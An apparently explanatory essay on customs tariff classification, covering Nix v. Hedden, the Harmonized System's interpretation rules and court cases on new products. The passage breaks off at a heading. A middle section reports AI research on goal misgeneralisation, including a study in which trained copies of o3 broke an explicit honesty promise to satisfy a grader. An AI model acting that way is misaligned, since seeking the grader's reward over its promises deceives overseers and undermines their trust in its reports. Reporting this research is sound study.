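# What tariff classification disputes teach about extending learned categories to novel cases

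## What is tariff classification, and what does it share with category learning in AI?

Tariff classification means assigning an imported product to one category in a legal list of goods. The category determines the customs duty, so importers and governments sometimes go to court over which category a product belongs in. The best-known American case is *Nix v. Hedden*, an 1893 Supreme Court decision about tomatoes.

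In the spring of 1886, four importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies into New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 imposed a duty of 10% of their value on vegetables "in their natural state", but let in fruits, "green, ripe, or dried", free. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the 10%. The importers paid under protest and sued to get the money back.

The trial in *Nix v. Hedden* consisted largely of reading from dictionaries. The importers' lawyer read out definitions of "fruit" and "vegetable", then asked two men who had sold both for thirty years whether the words had a different meaning in the trade. Neither thought so, though one added that traders used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain the seeds. Hedden's lawyer responded by reading the definitions of pea, egg plant, cucumber, squash and pepper, which all contain seeds but which a cook would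 call vegetables. In an oral ruling in 1889, Judge Lacombe directed a verdict for Hedden, the collector. He held that tariff words with no technical sense are words of common speech, and that a legislature chooses them with the people who must trade under them, "the community at large", in mind.

The Supreme Court agreed. Justice Gray found no evidence that the two words had a special meaning in commerce, so he gave them their ordinary meaning. Judges know that meaning as speakers of the language, and a dictionary could only remind them of it. Gray granted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But people grow all of these in kitchen gardens and eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, "and not, like fruits generally, as dessert".

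The Court therefore rejected the botanical definition, although nobody disputed the botany. The act taxed provisions, and the botanical definition would have put cucumbers and peas on the free list along with tomatoes, even though nearly everyone who bought or sold them called them vegetables. Gray cited an earlier case in which an importer had argued that beans were seeds. The Court had replied that walnuts are also seeds botanically, but that no one in commerce calls them seeds.

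For most produce, the botanical test for a fruit (whether the part people eat contains seeds) gives the same answer as the kitchen test (whether it is served at the end of a meal). Both tests classify an apple as a fruit and a cabbage as something else, so a merchant could sell apples and cabbages for a lifetime without learning which test the word "fruit" depended on. The tests disagree about a tomato, which has seeds but is usually served with the main course.

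### The list and the people who apply it

The 1883 act was a list that one country wrote for itself. Most national tariffs are now based on a shared list, the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. According to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies use it, and it covers over 98% of the merchandise in international trade.

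The list is organized as a tree. The WCO's *Harmonized System* (2024) describes 21 sections containing 96 chapters, which contain over 1,200 headings, most of them split into subheadings, for a total of more than 5,600 groups of goods. A heading has four digits and a subheading six, and the digits record the path down the tree. Chapter 10 covers cereals, and its first heading, 10.01, covers wheat and meslin (a mixture of wheat and rye). In the code 0303.11, the first two digits give Chapter 3, the next two its third heading, the fifth that heading's first subheading, and the sixth the first subdivision of that subheading. The current edition took effect in 2022. The WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) reports that the text of the next edition has been accepted; it will have 1,229 headings and 5,852 subheadings.

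The 1983 convention behind the system requires each party to use every heading and subheading in the shared part without addition or modification, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tariff classification of goods* (2025) explains. Each party must also apply the legal notes, which are binding texts attached to sections, chapters and subheadings, and may not alter their scope. These notes set many of the borders between categories. In the US tariff, for instance, a note to the chapter on plastics excludes anything that belongs in Chapter 95, which covers toys, and a note to Chapter 95 excludes tableware, kitchenware and similar articles with a utilitarian function. Anyone classifying a plastic bottle cap in the shape of a cartoon character has to read both. Six General Rules of Interpretation, applied in order, govern how to read headings and notes together.

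The WCO sets no duties. Countries set their own rates and may add digits after the sixth. The European Union uses eight digits, with two more for particular duties and measures. In the United States, Congress sets a duty rate for each eight-digit subheading, and the ninth and tenth digits are used only for statistics.

How much can hang on the choice? Rabinovitch, in *Bears, Backhoes, and Bottle Toppers*, a survey of one American judge's customs decisions, recounts a 1992 dispute over empty glass jars in the shape of a seated bear, which the food company Kraft brought in from Canada. Customs called them household glassware, at 38% of their value. Kraft called them containers for packing and marketing merchandise, which paid nothing. After a one-day trial the judge sided with Kraft, since people bought the jars for the jam. (That was under the older American schedule, which the HS-based one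 replaced in 1989.)

The importer makes the first classification. The American customs statute (govinfo, *Title 19—Customs Duties*) requires the importer to use "reasonable care" and to file the goods' declared value, their classification and the resulting duty rate. US Customs and Border Protection checks the filing and may reclassify the goods. An importer who disagrees can go to the Court of International Trade, which considers the question afresh. In the European Union, national customs authorities and courts do this work. The Court of Justice tells them how to interpret the headings but does not classify the product itself.

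### Categories learned from examples

An AI system usually learns its categories without a written list or definitions. Engineers give it labelled examples, or reward it for some outcomes and not others, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit. The result is a learned category, which depends on whatever features happened to accompany the label. If two features always occurred together in the examples, a system that tracks the wrong one scores as well as a system that tracks the right one. Its mistakes appear when it meets a case that has one feature without the other.

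People have had the same difficulty with their own concepts. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer for AI researchers, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and a person whose heart had stopped never responded again and their brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced until a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. In the primer's example, a police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People redefined death as the death of the brain, and they would have to redefine it again if anyone learned to rebuild brains.

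Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering, in which conditions change so much that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. They call the repair concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This definition gives the goal but not the method. Someone still has to decide which of the separated features is essential to the meaning, and earlier deaths don't help, because the heart and brain had failed together in practically all of them. The primer also claims that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features. A few pages of examples are thin support for such a broad claim, but the argument requires only that a great many concepts are.

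Image classifiers provide plainer examples. The primer mentions a system that seemed to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in X-rays until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, so it was of little use for untreated patients. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and connects it to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and no amount of further pointing will establish whether the word means a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life.

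The standard demonstration with an agent that acts, rather than only labels, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. The researchers then put it in random places, which made each such level an out-of-distribution case, meaning one that differs from the training examples in ways that matter to the category. The agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

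The reward in CoinRun was correct, a point that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress and generalize in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. The network's built-in biases and chance, such as its random starting values, determine which setting training produces. Their examples include a large language model, Gopher, which they prompted with ten worked sums, each containing exactly two unknown quantities whose values the model had to get from the user. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still produced a question about the value of 6.

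A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the tomato case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it usually went by colour rather than shape. The researchers say this was an error only if the trainers had wanted lines. Nothing in the training mazes showed whether they wanted lines or yellow things.

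One remedy is to train the system on cases where the features don't occur together. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the designers have to know beforehand which features might separate, and a few such cases are not always enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small world with apples, monsters, and shields that protected it from the monsters. Only apples earned points. Because the training episodes were short, monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always worth having. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone and gathered fewer apples as a result, even though it had never received a point for a shield.

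Another remedy is to ask a human which goal is intended. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent in the game *CoinRun* see some of the changed levels without any reward. It came up with two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a human chose between them from a pair of pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 72% of new levels, compared with 59% for an ordinary agent and 56% for moving rightwards at random. This gain took only one human answer, but it required the right goal to be one of the two candidates, and the algorithm is proprietary.

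CoinRun left open whether anyone can predict which feature a system will learn to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks in mazes and tested them with pairs of objects they had not seen together. A simple score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from early training persisted through later training. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found in their maze. This suggests that the preferred feature depends on details of the set-up and that there is no general rule about colours and shapes. Brown and Young could still predict much of the behaviour from the training history, at least in worlds this small.

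The other question concerns language models, where the features that go together are harder to separate. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A copy from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time under the first version and 9% under the second.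 A copy from early in training broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

These copies came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe a released product. The direction of the change is still troubling, because the CoinRun remedy of moving the coin does not transfer easily. A trainer cannot so simply reward a model for defying the grader, since the grader's approval is the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes a similar general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

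### What the two problems share

A customs officer classifying an unfamiliar product and a trained system handling an unfamiliar input both rely on a limited set of cases that people have already sorted. In most of those cases, the features that now point to different categories pointed to the same one. Both must also settle on a single answer. The Nixes' tomatoes had to be either dutiable or duty-free, and an agent in a level with the coin on the left has to go left or right. Franklin and colleagues also see the likeness to law, observing that much of what parliaments do is clarify concepts when novel situations arise.

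Unlike a learned category, a tariff category has a text to consult. The West Indian tomatoes in *Nix v. Hedden* had many features, but no lawyer could have argued that "vegetable" meant red things or things that arrive in spring. The words of the act narrowed the dispute to two candidates, and Lacombe could add a rule about whose usage decides between them. Langosco and colleagues had no such text, so they had to infer from the agent's behaviour that it had learned to move right. They ran further experiments to rule out the rival explanation that it was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level.

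Still, the text mattered less in 1893 than this contrast implies. Gray decided the case from what the judges already knew about vegetables, not from dictionary definitions, and they had presumably learned this as everybody does, from examples at meals. The written category could safely depend on a learned one because the judges, the witnesses and the greengrocers of New York had all learned more or less the same one. Rane and colleagues argue that people cannot yet assume that an AI system using the same words has learned the same categories. Even if an engineer gives a language model a written rule as precise as any tariff heading, the model will still interpret it through categories that it learned from examples.

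## In what order are the classification rules applied, and why do they always give an answer?

The judges in *Nix v. Hedden* had two words, "fruit" and "vegetable", and no instructions for choosing between them. The Harmonized System comes with instructions. Its six General Rules of Interpretation (GRI) fill about a page in Bangladesh Customs' *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System*. Written as a procedure, they look roughly like this:

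```
CLASSIFY(product)
  options = all headings
  repeat
    GRI 1     keep the options whose wording covers the product,
              and obey any legal note that puts it in or keeps it out
    GRI 2     while doing so, read
              (a) the name of an article as covering it
                  unfinished or in pieces
              (b) the name of a material as covering
                  mixtures that contain it
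    if one option remains:
              choose it
    if two or more remain:
    GRI 3(a)  choose the most specific description; failing that,
    GRI 3(b)  choose by the part that gives the product its
              essential character; failing that,
    GRI 3(c)  choose the option that comes last in numerical order
    if none remains:
    GRI 4     find the most similar product and choose its category
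    GRI 6     options = subheadings one level below the choice
  until the choice has no subheadings
  GRI 5       give a fitted case or ordinary packing
              the same code as its contents
```

In the first step, the classifier reads the headings and legal notes and looks for a heading that covers the product. The titles of sections and chapters have no legal force, since no short title could list everything beneath it. Many goods can be classified by the first step alone. The Explanatory Notes, the WCO's official but non-binding commentary, give the example of live horses, which have heading 01.01. The Australian Comptroller-General of Customs' *Appellant's Post-Hearing Note* (2019), written for a case about vitamins, reprints that commentary for all six rules.

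A legal note can settle a classification before anyone compares headings. An eighteenth-century painting is both a painting and an antique, and Chapter 97 has a heading for each. A note to the chapter puts it with the paintings, so the classifier doesn't have to decide which description is more specific. Notes that exclude goods can also determine which chapter to check first. One note excludes from the section on machinery everything that belongs in Chapter 90, which covers instruments. In the *Liebert* cases of 1992 and 1993, which the Comptroller-General of Customs cites, Australian federal judges held that a classifier must therefore try Chapter 90 first. If a heading there covers the machine, it is classified there, even if it would fit better among the machinery.

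GRI 2 widens the headings. A bicycle without its saddle and tyres is still classified as a bicycle, and so is a bicycle that arrives in pieces, however hard it is to assemble. An unfinished article qualifies only if it already has the essential character of the finished one. A plain length of plastic tube does not count as a bottle, but a tube with one closed end and a thread for a screw cap does, even though a factory still has to expand it to its final size. The second half of the rule covers mixed materials, so a heading for articles of cork can also include articles made partly of cork. This does not apply where a heading expressly excludes mixtures, as the one for lard oil does, or where an added material changes the goods so much that they no longer fit the heading's description.

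This widening creates ties, because an article of cork and plastic that might fit neither heading if both meant pure materials can fit both under GRI 2(b). GRI 3 breaks ties with three tests, applied in strict order: the more specific description, then the material or component that gives the product its essential character, then the highest number among the headings that fit equally well.

Under GRI 5, containers are usually classified with their contents. A violin case imported with its violin, for example, goes under the violin's heading. A silver caddy full of tea is an exception, because the caddy gives the whole its essential character. Ordinary packing is also classified with its contents, but customs may classify it separately if it is clearly suitable for repeated use, like a steel cylinder for compressed gas.

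Under GRI 6, the classifier repeats the steps among the subheadings, one level at a time, comparing only subheadings at the same level. A six-digit description may fit a product perfectly and still not apply, because the classifier has already chosen a different five-digit subheading. In *Uroplasty* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered sterile silicone flakes that doctors inject to treat incontinence. The court rejected the headings for raw silicone and for medicines and chose the one that includes appliances for implanting in the body. None of the subheadings under that heading named the product, so the court classified it under "other appliances".

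### Why the vaguer tests come later

Judge Restani, whose customs cases Rabinovitch surveyed, reviewed this sequence in *Telebrands Corporation v. United States* (2012) because there seemed to be confusion about it in some decisions of the Court of International Trade. She wrote that the American tariff is designed so that "most classification questions can be answered by GRI 1", without the "less precise inquiries" of GRI 3.

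The rules are applied in numerical order partly by custom. GRI 1 refers only to "the following provisions", without saying that they apply in numerical order. Restani found in a drafting record from January 1983 that Australia had proposed saying so. The other members declined because everyone already worked that way. Austria wanted to loosen the priority of headings and notes over the later rules, but no other member supported this.

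Taking the tests in a different order can change the answer. Smiszek's article on GRI 4 discusses a pet carriage, a wheeled frame with a handle and a fabric compartment for the animal. In 2007, American customs officials classified it under heading 8716, which includes "other vehicles, not mechanically propelled". Sorting by resemblance would have put it with baby carriages in heading 8715, because it looks very much like a baby stroller. Smiszek thinks the officials were right, because a description that covers the product, however general, takes precedence over one that covers only something similar. A system that had learned about carriages from examples alone might well go by resemblance, which is the last test under the customs rules.

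The later tests also leave more room for disagreement. Anyone can check whether a product is a fishing rod, but specificity, essential character and similarity require more judgment. Smiszek observes that two experienced classifiers can reach different conclusions under these tests, both legally defensible. Applying the tests late means that fewer products reach them, though it doesn't make them more precise.

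### Two Latvian cases that went to the last tie-break

From March 2009 to January 2010 the company Latvijas propāna gāze imported liquefied petroleum gas from Russia. It declared the gas under 2711 19 00, a residual subheading (one for goods that no more specific category covers), where the duty was 0%. The tax office decided that the gas belonged with propane or butane and demanded import duty, value added tax and a penalty. According to the Supreme Court of Latvia's *The Supreme Court suspends proceedings and refers to the Court of Justice* (2015), the gas contained 58.32% propane and propylene together, no more than 39.99% butane and butylene, and 0.32% methane, ethane and ethylene.

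Nobody disputed heading 2711, which covers petroleum gases, so the dispute was over which of its subheadings applied under GRI 6. The wording alone did not settle this, because the gas was a mixture and, under GRI 2(b), a subheading for propane can extend to mixtures that contain propane. Specificity did not settle it either, because GRI 3(a) treats descriptions that each cover only part of a mixture as equally specific. The next test was essential character, for which the tax office relied on the predominance of propane.

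The quality certificate gave figures only for groups of gases, so much of the 58.32% might have been propylene. A Latvian regional court had seen the certificate of another gas in which propylene did exceed propane. Riga Technical University had also advised that no single substance gave the gas its character. In its 2016 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to presume that the largest ingredient gives such a mixture its essential character. Because GRI 3(b) could not decide the classification, the court applied GRI 3(c), which selects the last of the competing codes. That was the importer's own code, 2711 19 00. Kataja (2016), in *The Supreme Court upholds the judgment of the regional court*, reports that the Latvian judges then made a final ruling against the tax office.

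This tie was slightly odd, because a residual subheading exists for goods that the named subheadings do not cover, so one would expect it either to apply outright or to be ruled out. In February 2020, American customs officials ruled on a frozen mix of strawberries, blueberries, blackberries and raspberries, 25% of each. They classified it under "Other: Other" among frozen fruit by GRI 1, without a tie-break. The ruling came up again in *Nature's Touch Frozen Foods (West) Inc. v. United States*. Both mixtures ended in a residual subheading, but the officials and the European judges disagreed, in effect, about whether the wording alone settled the classification.

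*SIA Kurcums Metal v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2012), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a cable that no residual category covered. Kurcums Metal imported it from Russia in 2007 for making deep-sea fishing nets. Its core was polypropylene, a plastic, wound with steel thread up to 1 mm thick. Six more strands of polypropylene and steel surrounded the core in a plait, and the finished cable measured 10 to 30 mm across. The importer declared it as polypropylene rope, under 5607 49 11. The tax office classified it as steel cable, under 7312 10 98, and charged an anti-dumping duty (an extra charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices) on top of the ordinary duty, plus a fine.

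The judges tried each test in turn:

| Step | Result for the cable |
|---|---|
| GRI 1 | As it stood, it was neither a polypropylene rope nor a steel one |
| GRI 3(a) | Each subheading described only one of the two materials, so neither was more specific |
| GRI 3(b) | Without either material, it would apparently no longer work as a cable for deep-sea nets |
| GRI 3(c) | 7312 comes after 5607, so it went with steel |

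The parties had argued mostly about whether the cable's strength came from the steel, as the tax office claimed, or from the polypropylene, as the importer claimed. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the documents did not establish that either material alone gave the cable its character, but it left the Latvian court to check this against the facts. If the Latvian court agreed, the cable would be classified by heading number.

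### Why no product is left without a category

The procedure always ends because it covers every number of headings that a product might fit after GRI 1 and 2. If one heading fits, the classifier takes it. If several fit, GRI 3 applies, and its last step always settles the choice by taking the heading with the highest number, since no two headings share a number. If none fits, GRI 4 applies. The same holds at each level below the headings, and there are only a few levels.

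As Smiszek points out, GRI 3 and GRI 4 are alternatives rather than consecutive steps, despite their numbering. GRI 3 applies only when there is more than one candidate heading, and GRI 3(c) can always choose between them, so a classifier reaches GRI 4 only when there are no candidates.

In practice $n is hardly ever zero, because the HS has residual headings, which Smiszek finds in every chapter. Heading 3926 covers other articles of plastic, 7326 other articles of iron or steel, and 7020 other articles of glass, so a plastic object that nobody has thought of yet already has a heading. The same is true of natural products. European judges once had to classify ling, a relative of cod that the relevant tariff heading did not name. Their adviser, the advocate general, found in 1996 that the position "Other" was "sufficiently capacious" to hold it, and the judges agreed that they did not need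 GRI 3 or 4. The drawback is that a residual heading conveys very little, since a code of 3926 means only that something is plastic and that no better description was found.

Smiszek searched the American customs database, which holds more than 200,000 rulings, and found fewer than twenty classifications that rest on GRI 4. Several cover the same goods, including three for ponytail holders and three for pompoms. He finds some of them doubtful. In 2017, for instance, officials used GRI 4 to classify wooden decking panels, although the residual heading for other articles of wood seemed to cover them.

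One of the rulings, from 1990, concerned an Australian chum, a bait that anglers scatter in the water to attract fish. Officials rejected every heading they considered under GRI 1, including 9507, which covers fishing tackle. They then applied GRI 4, which, unlike the other rules, doesn't require the product itself to match a heading's words. They classified the chum in 9507 because it was most similar to the goods there, while conceding that the drafters had arguably meant to leave natural bait out of that heading.

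The rules do not define similarity, and the Explanatory Notes mention only description, character and purpose. Smiszek infers from the text that the classifier should first look for similar products in the world, without opening the tariff, then pick the closest, and finally look up where that product belongs under GRI 1 to 3. Limiting the last step to GRI 1 to 3 helps guarantee an answer, because if the similar product could itself depend on GRI 4, the search might never end.

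GRI 4 does not override the legal notes. In the Australian vitamin case, a tribunal also had to classify preparations of garcinia, a fruit extract taken for weight loss. It found no heading that directly applied and used GRI 4 to classify them with medicines in Chapter 30. A note to that chapter excludes food supplements, but the tribunal held that it did not cover these goods. The Comptroller-General of Customs argued that goods excluded by the note could not return to the chapter through any later rule, including GRI 4, and the importer never disputed this. According to Smiszek, the High Court upheld the outcome in 2020.

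*Telebrands* shows how much the guarantee of an answer depends on careful drafting. The product was the PedEgg, an egg-shaped tool that slices calluses off feet, sold with emery pads that stick to the outside. The parties agreed that it was cutlery, in heading 8214. The importer called it a pedicure set, but Judge Restani held that it was a single instrument with an accessory and put it in the residual subheading for other cutlery, 8214.90.90. Rabinovitch notes that an appeals court affirmed the decision in 2013.

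Yet subheading 8214.20 covers pedicure "sets and instruments", and a callus remover sounds like a pedicure instrument. The United States had added digits that divided the subheading into a closed list of tools, such as nail files and clippers, and a provision for sets, with no "other" category for an instrument that fit neither. A strict reading of GRI 6, one level at a time, would seem to keep the PedEgg inside 8214.20, where only GRI 4 could classify it. Restani noted in a footnote that the court did not have to decide whether the American digits conflicted with the international text.

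The procedure therefore guarantees that every classifier will reach some category. Two classifiers may still reach different categories, because they can disagree about how many headings fit or about which of them "equally merit consideration" under GRI 3(c).

### Is the last tie-break arbitrary?

Choosing 73 over 56 because it is the higher number is plainly arbitrary, but it had real consequences for the fishing cable. The European Union had aimed its anti-dumping duty at steel cables more than 3 mm thick, and no steel thread in this one was thicker than 1 mm. The Latvian Supreme Court asked whether charging the duty would be disproportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the duty's effect could not influence the classification, since the duty depends on the classification and not the other way round.

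Settling ties by the order of the headings is better than settling them by duty rate, even if it looks harsh. If ties went to the heading with the lower duty, importers would gain from every tie, and because countries set their own rates, the same cable could count as steel in one country and as plastic in another. If ties went to the higher duty, the treasury would gain instead, and classifications could still differ between countries. The order of the headings is the same in every country that uses the HS, and anyone with a copy can check it. It also doesn't consistently favour importers or the treasury. It gave the gas importer a duty of 0% and pointed the cable importer towards an anti-dumping duty.

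A settled answer is also useful in itself, because the importer needs a code to price the goods and the customs officer needs one to release them. When two headings fit equally well, neither choice is a mistake, so an arbitrary choice sacrifices little accuracy and ends the argument. The European judges name legal certainty and ease of verification as reasons to classify goods by their objective characteristics. These reasons also naturally support GRI 3(c), although the judges did not offer them in its defence.

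It is weaker than it sounds, though, because people have to agree that there is a tie before they can break it. A Latvian regional court had already applied GRI 3(c) to the cable in December 2010 and chosen 7312. The importer appealed, and the European judgment came in November 2012, more than four years after the tax office's decision. The litigation was about essential character, so the ease of comparing 56 with 73 did nothing to shorten it.

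The defence also applies only to the decision about this cable. As the judges read the words, it was not a steel cable in any ordinary sense. Someone trying to learn what "steel cable" means from a list of goods in heading 7312 would need to know which rule put each of them there, and some customs rulings, such as the 2007 ruling on the pet carriage, cite no rule.

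## When does an old category cover a product invented later or given new functions?

The people who wrote headings 5607 and 7312 knew about both polypropylene and steel, so the fishing cable dispute was about how to classify a combination of familiar materials. Other products are newer than the headings. For these, a classifier has to decide at the first step, GRI 1, whether words chosen for older goods also cover the new one. The six rules give little help with that, so judges and trade panels have had to decide case by case.

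### A surgical microscope and a doll with pages

American judges presume that a named-article heading, one that describes goods by name and not by use, covers every form of the article. A standard authority is *Carl Zeiss, Inc. v. United States* (1999), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of International Trade. In 1994 and 1995 Zeiss imported a microscope from Germany with a stand, a camera and other accessories, all tailored for neurosurgery. Customs classified it under heading 9011, "compound optical microscopes", and charged duty. Zeiss wanted it classified under a duty-free subheading of heading 9018, which covers medical and surgical instruments. Zeiss conceded that its microscope met the dictionary definition of the term in heading 9011, since it magnified the image in more than one stage, but argued that the term commonly meant microscopes for laboratories,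 research and industry.

The judges disagreed, quoting a 1968 decision that a name without terms of limitation "will ordinarily include all forms of the named article". A court should not add a restriction on use unless the name itself suggests one. An importer can escape the ordinary meaning only by proving that the trade gives the word a different meaning that is definite, uniform and general. Zeiss had shown only that it sold its own product as a surgical instrument. The judges cited a 1946 case in which merchants did not market kumquats as oranges, but this did not prove that the tariff word "orange" excluded them. The microscope was undeniably a surgical instrument too, so both headings fitted, and the court chose the microscope heading because it was more specific.

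Rabinovitch states the principle more broadly, as extending to new and improved forms, and cites both *Carl Zeiss* and a 1996 decision, *Casio, Inc. v. United States*, although the decision in *Carl Zeiss* did not depend on whether surgical microscopes were new. The extension is natural because if a name covers all forms of an article, it should not matter when a form appeared. A tariff that dropped a product from its named heading at each improvement would also soon have very little left in those headings.

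An older, opposing idea is that a product can be "more than" the article the tariff names. In *Dan-Dee Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1986), Judge Restani had to classify "Tell A Story Dolls", stuffed cloth figures from Taiwan with three or four apron-like flaps. Lifting a flap gave the figure a new face and uncovered another page of a story. The last of the Little Red Riding Hood figure's four flaps had the wolf's face. Customs classified the figures as dolls, with a duty of 17.5%, while the importer argued that they were toys under a residual provision that let them in duty-free.

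After a trial, Restani held that the products were more than dolls. A child could hold and mother one, but an older child or an adult could also read it, and the book was central to how the company marketed it. She did not think they were toy books either, which left the general provision for toys.

One could equally describe these figures as an improved form of doll. The two principles are compatible if the test is what the addition does. Zeiss's stand and camera helped a surgeon see small things, which is what microscopes are for, whereas the flaps let a doll also serve as a book. Neither court stated this test, and it leaves open how substantial the second function has to be.

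A product can also look like the named article and be something else. Three years after the doll case, in *House of Lloyd, Inc. v. United States*, Customs tried to classify an angel for the top of a Christmas tree as a doll. The maker had shaped a string of lights into the angel using wire, paper and gauze, and it had few doll-like features apart from its plastic head. Restani rejected "a blanket rule" that any decoration with a doll-like feature is a doll, and classified the angel as an electrical article.

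Both decisions applied the older American schedule. Dolls and other toys now share one duty-free provision, so importers have little reason to dispute the distinction, as Rabinovitch remarks. The same problem now arises with machines.

### Leggings, a Nissan and a mini excavator

Three later cases before the same judge show what a court looks at when the product is new or its name is in doubt.

*Regaliti, Inc. v. United States* (1992) concerned the classification of leggings, then a new product. The leggings were cotton with 5% spandex, and Customs had classified them as women's trousers. The importer argued that they were tights or, failing that, belonged in the residual provision for other cotton garments. Witnesses testified that people in fashion did not think of leggings as trousers, though they fitted the general description of pants. Judge Restani readily found that leggings fell under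 the trousers heading, because it covered knitted garments for the lower body that people wear in the street. It was harder to decide whether they were also tights, in which case the tights heading would have prevailed under the rules of the time.

Dictionaries did not help Restani much in deciding whether leggings were tights, because definitions of fashionable legwear go out of date so quickly. She looked instead at the tariff heading, which listed tights with panty hose, stockings and socks. These are all hosiery, which people generally think of as underwear. Shops, however, displayed the leggings on pants hangers among the street clothes. The importer pointed out that women exercised in them. Restani answered that members of health clubs would probably not consider themselves to be exercising in their underwear, and she concluded that leggings were a new type of pants.

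*Marubeni America Corp. v. United States* (1993) concerned whether the two-door Nissan Pathfinder, a sports utility vehicle, belonged under the tariff heading for motor vehicles that transport goods or the one for vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Judge Restani compared the Pathfinder with a related Nissan model, the Hardbody pick-up, which counted as a truck. Nissan's designers had made numerous changes to the Pathfinder to accommodate passengers. It could carry less cargo than the Hardbody and about as much as a station wagon, which the passenger-vehicle heading mentions by name. Regulators and the industry treated such vehicles as a kind of truck, but she held that their usage did not control the tariff.

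*Norca Engineered Products, LLC v. United States* (2023) concerned cast-iron counterweights from China for mini excavators. The parties agreed on the first eight digits of the tariff code. The last two depended on whether a mini excavator is a "backhoe", and they determined whether the counterweights were subject to an additional duty on Chinese goods. The importer pointed to marketing material in which "backhoe" seemed to mean a different machine. Restani relied on dictionaries, which define a backhoe as a machine with a jointed arm that digs towards the vehicle, a description that fits mini excavators. She also relied on the structure of the tariff. A subheading for shovels and excavators that can turn full circle is divided into one line for backhoes and similar machines and another for "other", so in the tariff a backhoe is a kind of excavator. She could not accept a trade meaning that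 conflicted with that hierarchy.

Evidence that succeeded in one of these cases failed in another. Dictionaries were nearly useless for tights but decisive for backhoes, and the way shops sold leggings counted for much more than the way dealers advertised excavators. The different treatment of sales evidence is less inconsistent than it looks. The pants hangers helped to show what sort of garment the leggings were, whereas the excavator advertisements were meant to show what the tariff word meant, and an importer who wants to change that meaning has to meet the strict test that defeated Zeiss. Still, even though the same judge wrote all three opinions, a lawyer who had read only the first two could hardly have foreseen that a dictionary would settle the third.

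In each decision, Restani put the new product, or its parts, in an old category with a definite description, even though the leggings and the excavators could each have gone to a residual one. If this is typical, such categories gradually come to include products their drafters never saw.

### When a machine has several functions

The HS drafters anticipated part of this problem for machinery. A legal note to Section XVI, which contains Chapters 84 and 85, covers composite machines that perform two or more complementary or alternative functions. Customs classifies such a machine as if it were only the machine that performs its principal function. Like other legal notes, this one applies before the tie-breaks of GRI 3. Customs can therefore classify a printer that also scans by its main function, without deciding whether it is more than a printer.

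The principal-function note, however, covers only machines of Chapters 84 and 85. Printers were in Chapter 84, but until the 2007 edition of the HS, photocopiers had a heading in Chapter 90, among the optical instruments. So when office machines began to print, scan and copy, customs officials could not use the note to choose between the printer and photocopier headings. In the EU, printers for computers were duty-free, while the relevant photocopiers carried a 6% duty.

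The Court of Justice of the European Union considered machines that print, scan and copy in *Kip Europe* (2008). A note to Chapter 84 required a unit of a computer to be "of a kind solely or principally used" with computers. The court read "of a kind" as referring to the design and intended use shown by a machine's objective characteristics, not to how a particular buyer used it. If copying was secondary to printing and scanning, the machine was a computer unit. If copying was equally important, both the computer-unit and photocopier headings fitted and GRI 3 applied, whose last tie-break led to the photocopier heading. The court suggested several criteria for judging the importance of copying, including the number of pages a machine could copy per minute.

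This procedure is orderly, but its result depends on weighing functions against each other when they share the same parts. The machine's scanner and print engine also do the copying.

### The 1996 promise of zero duty

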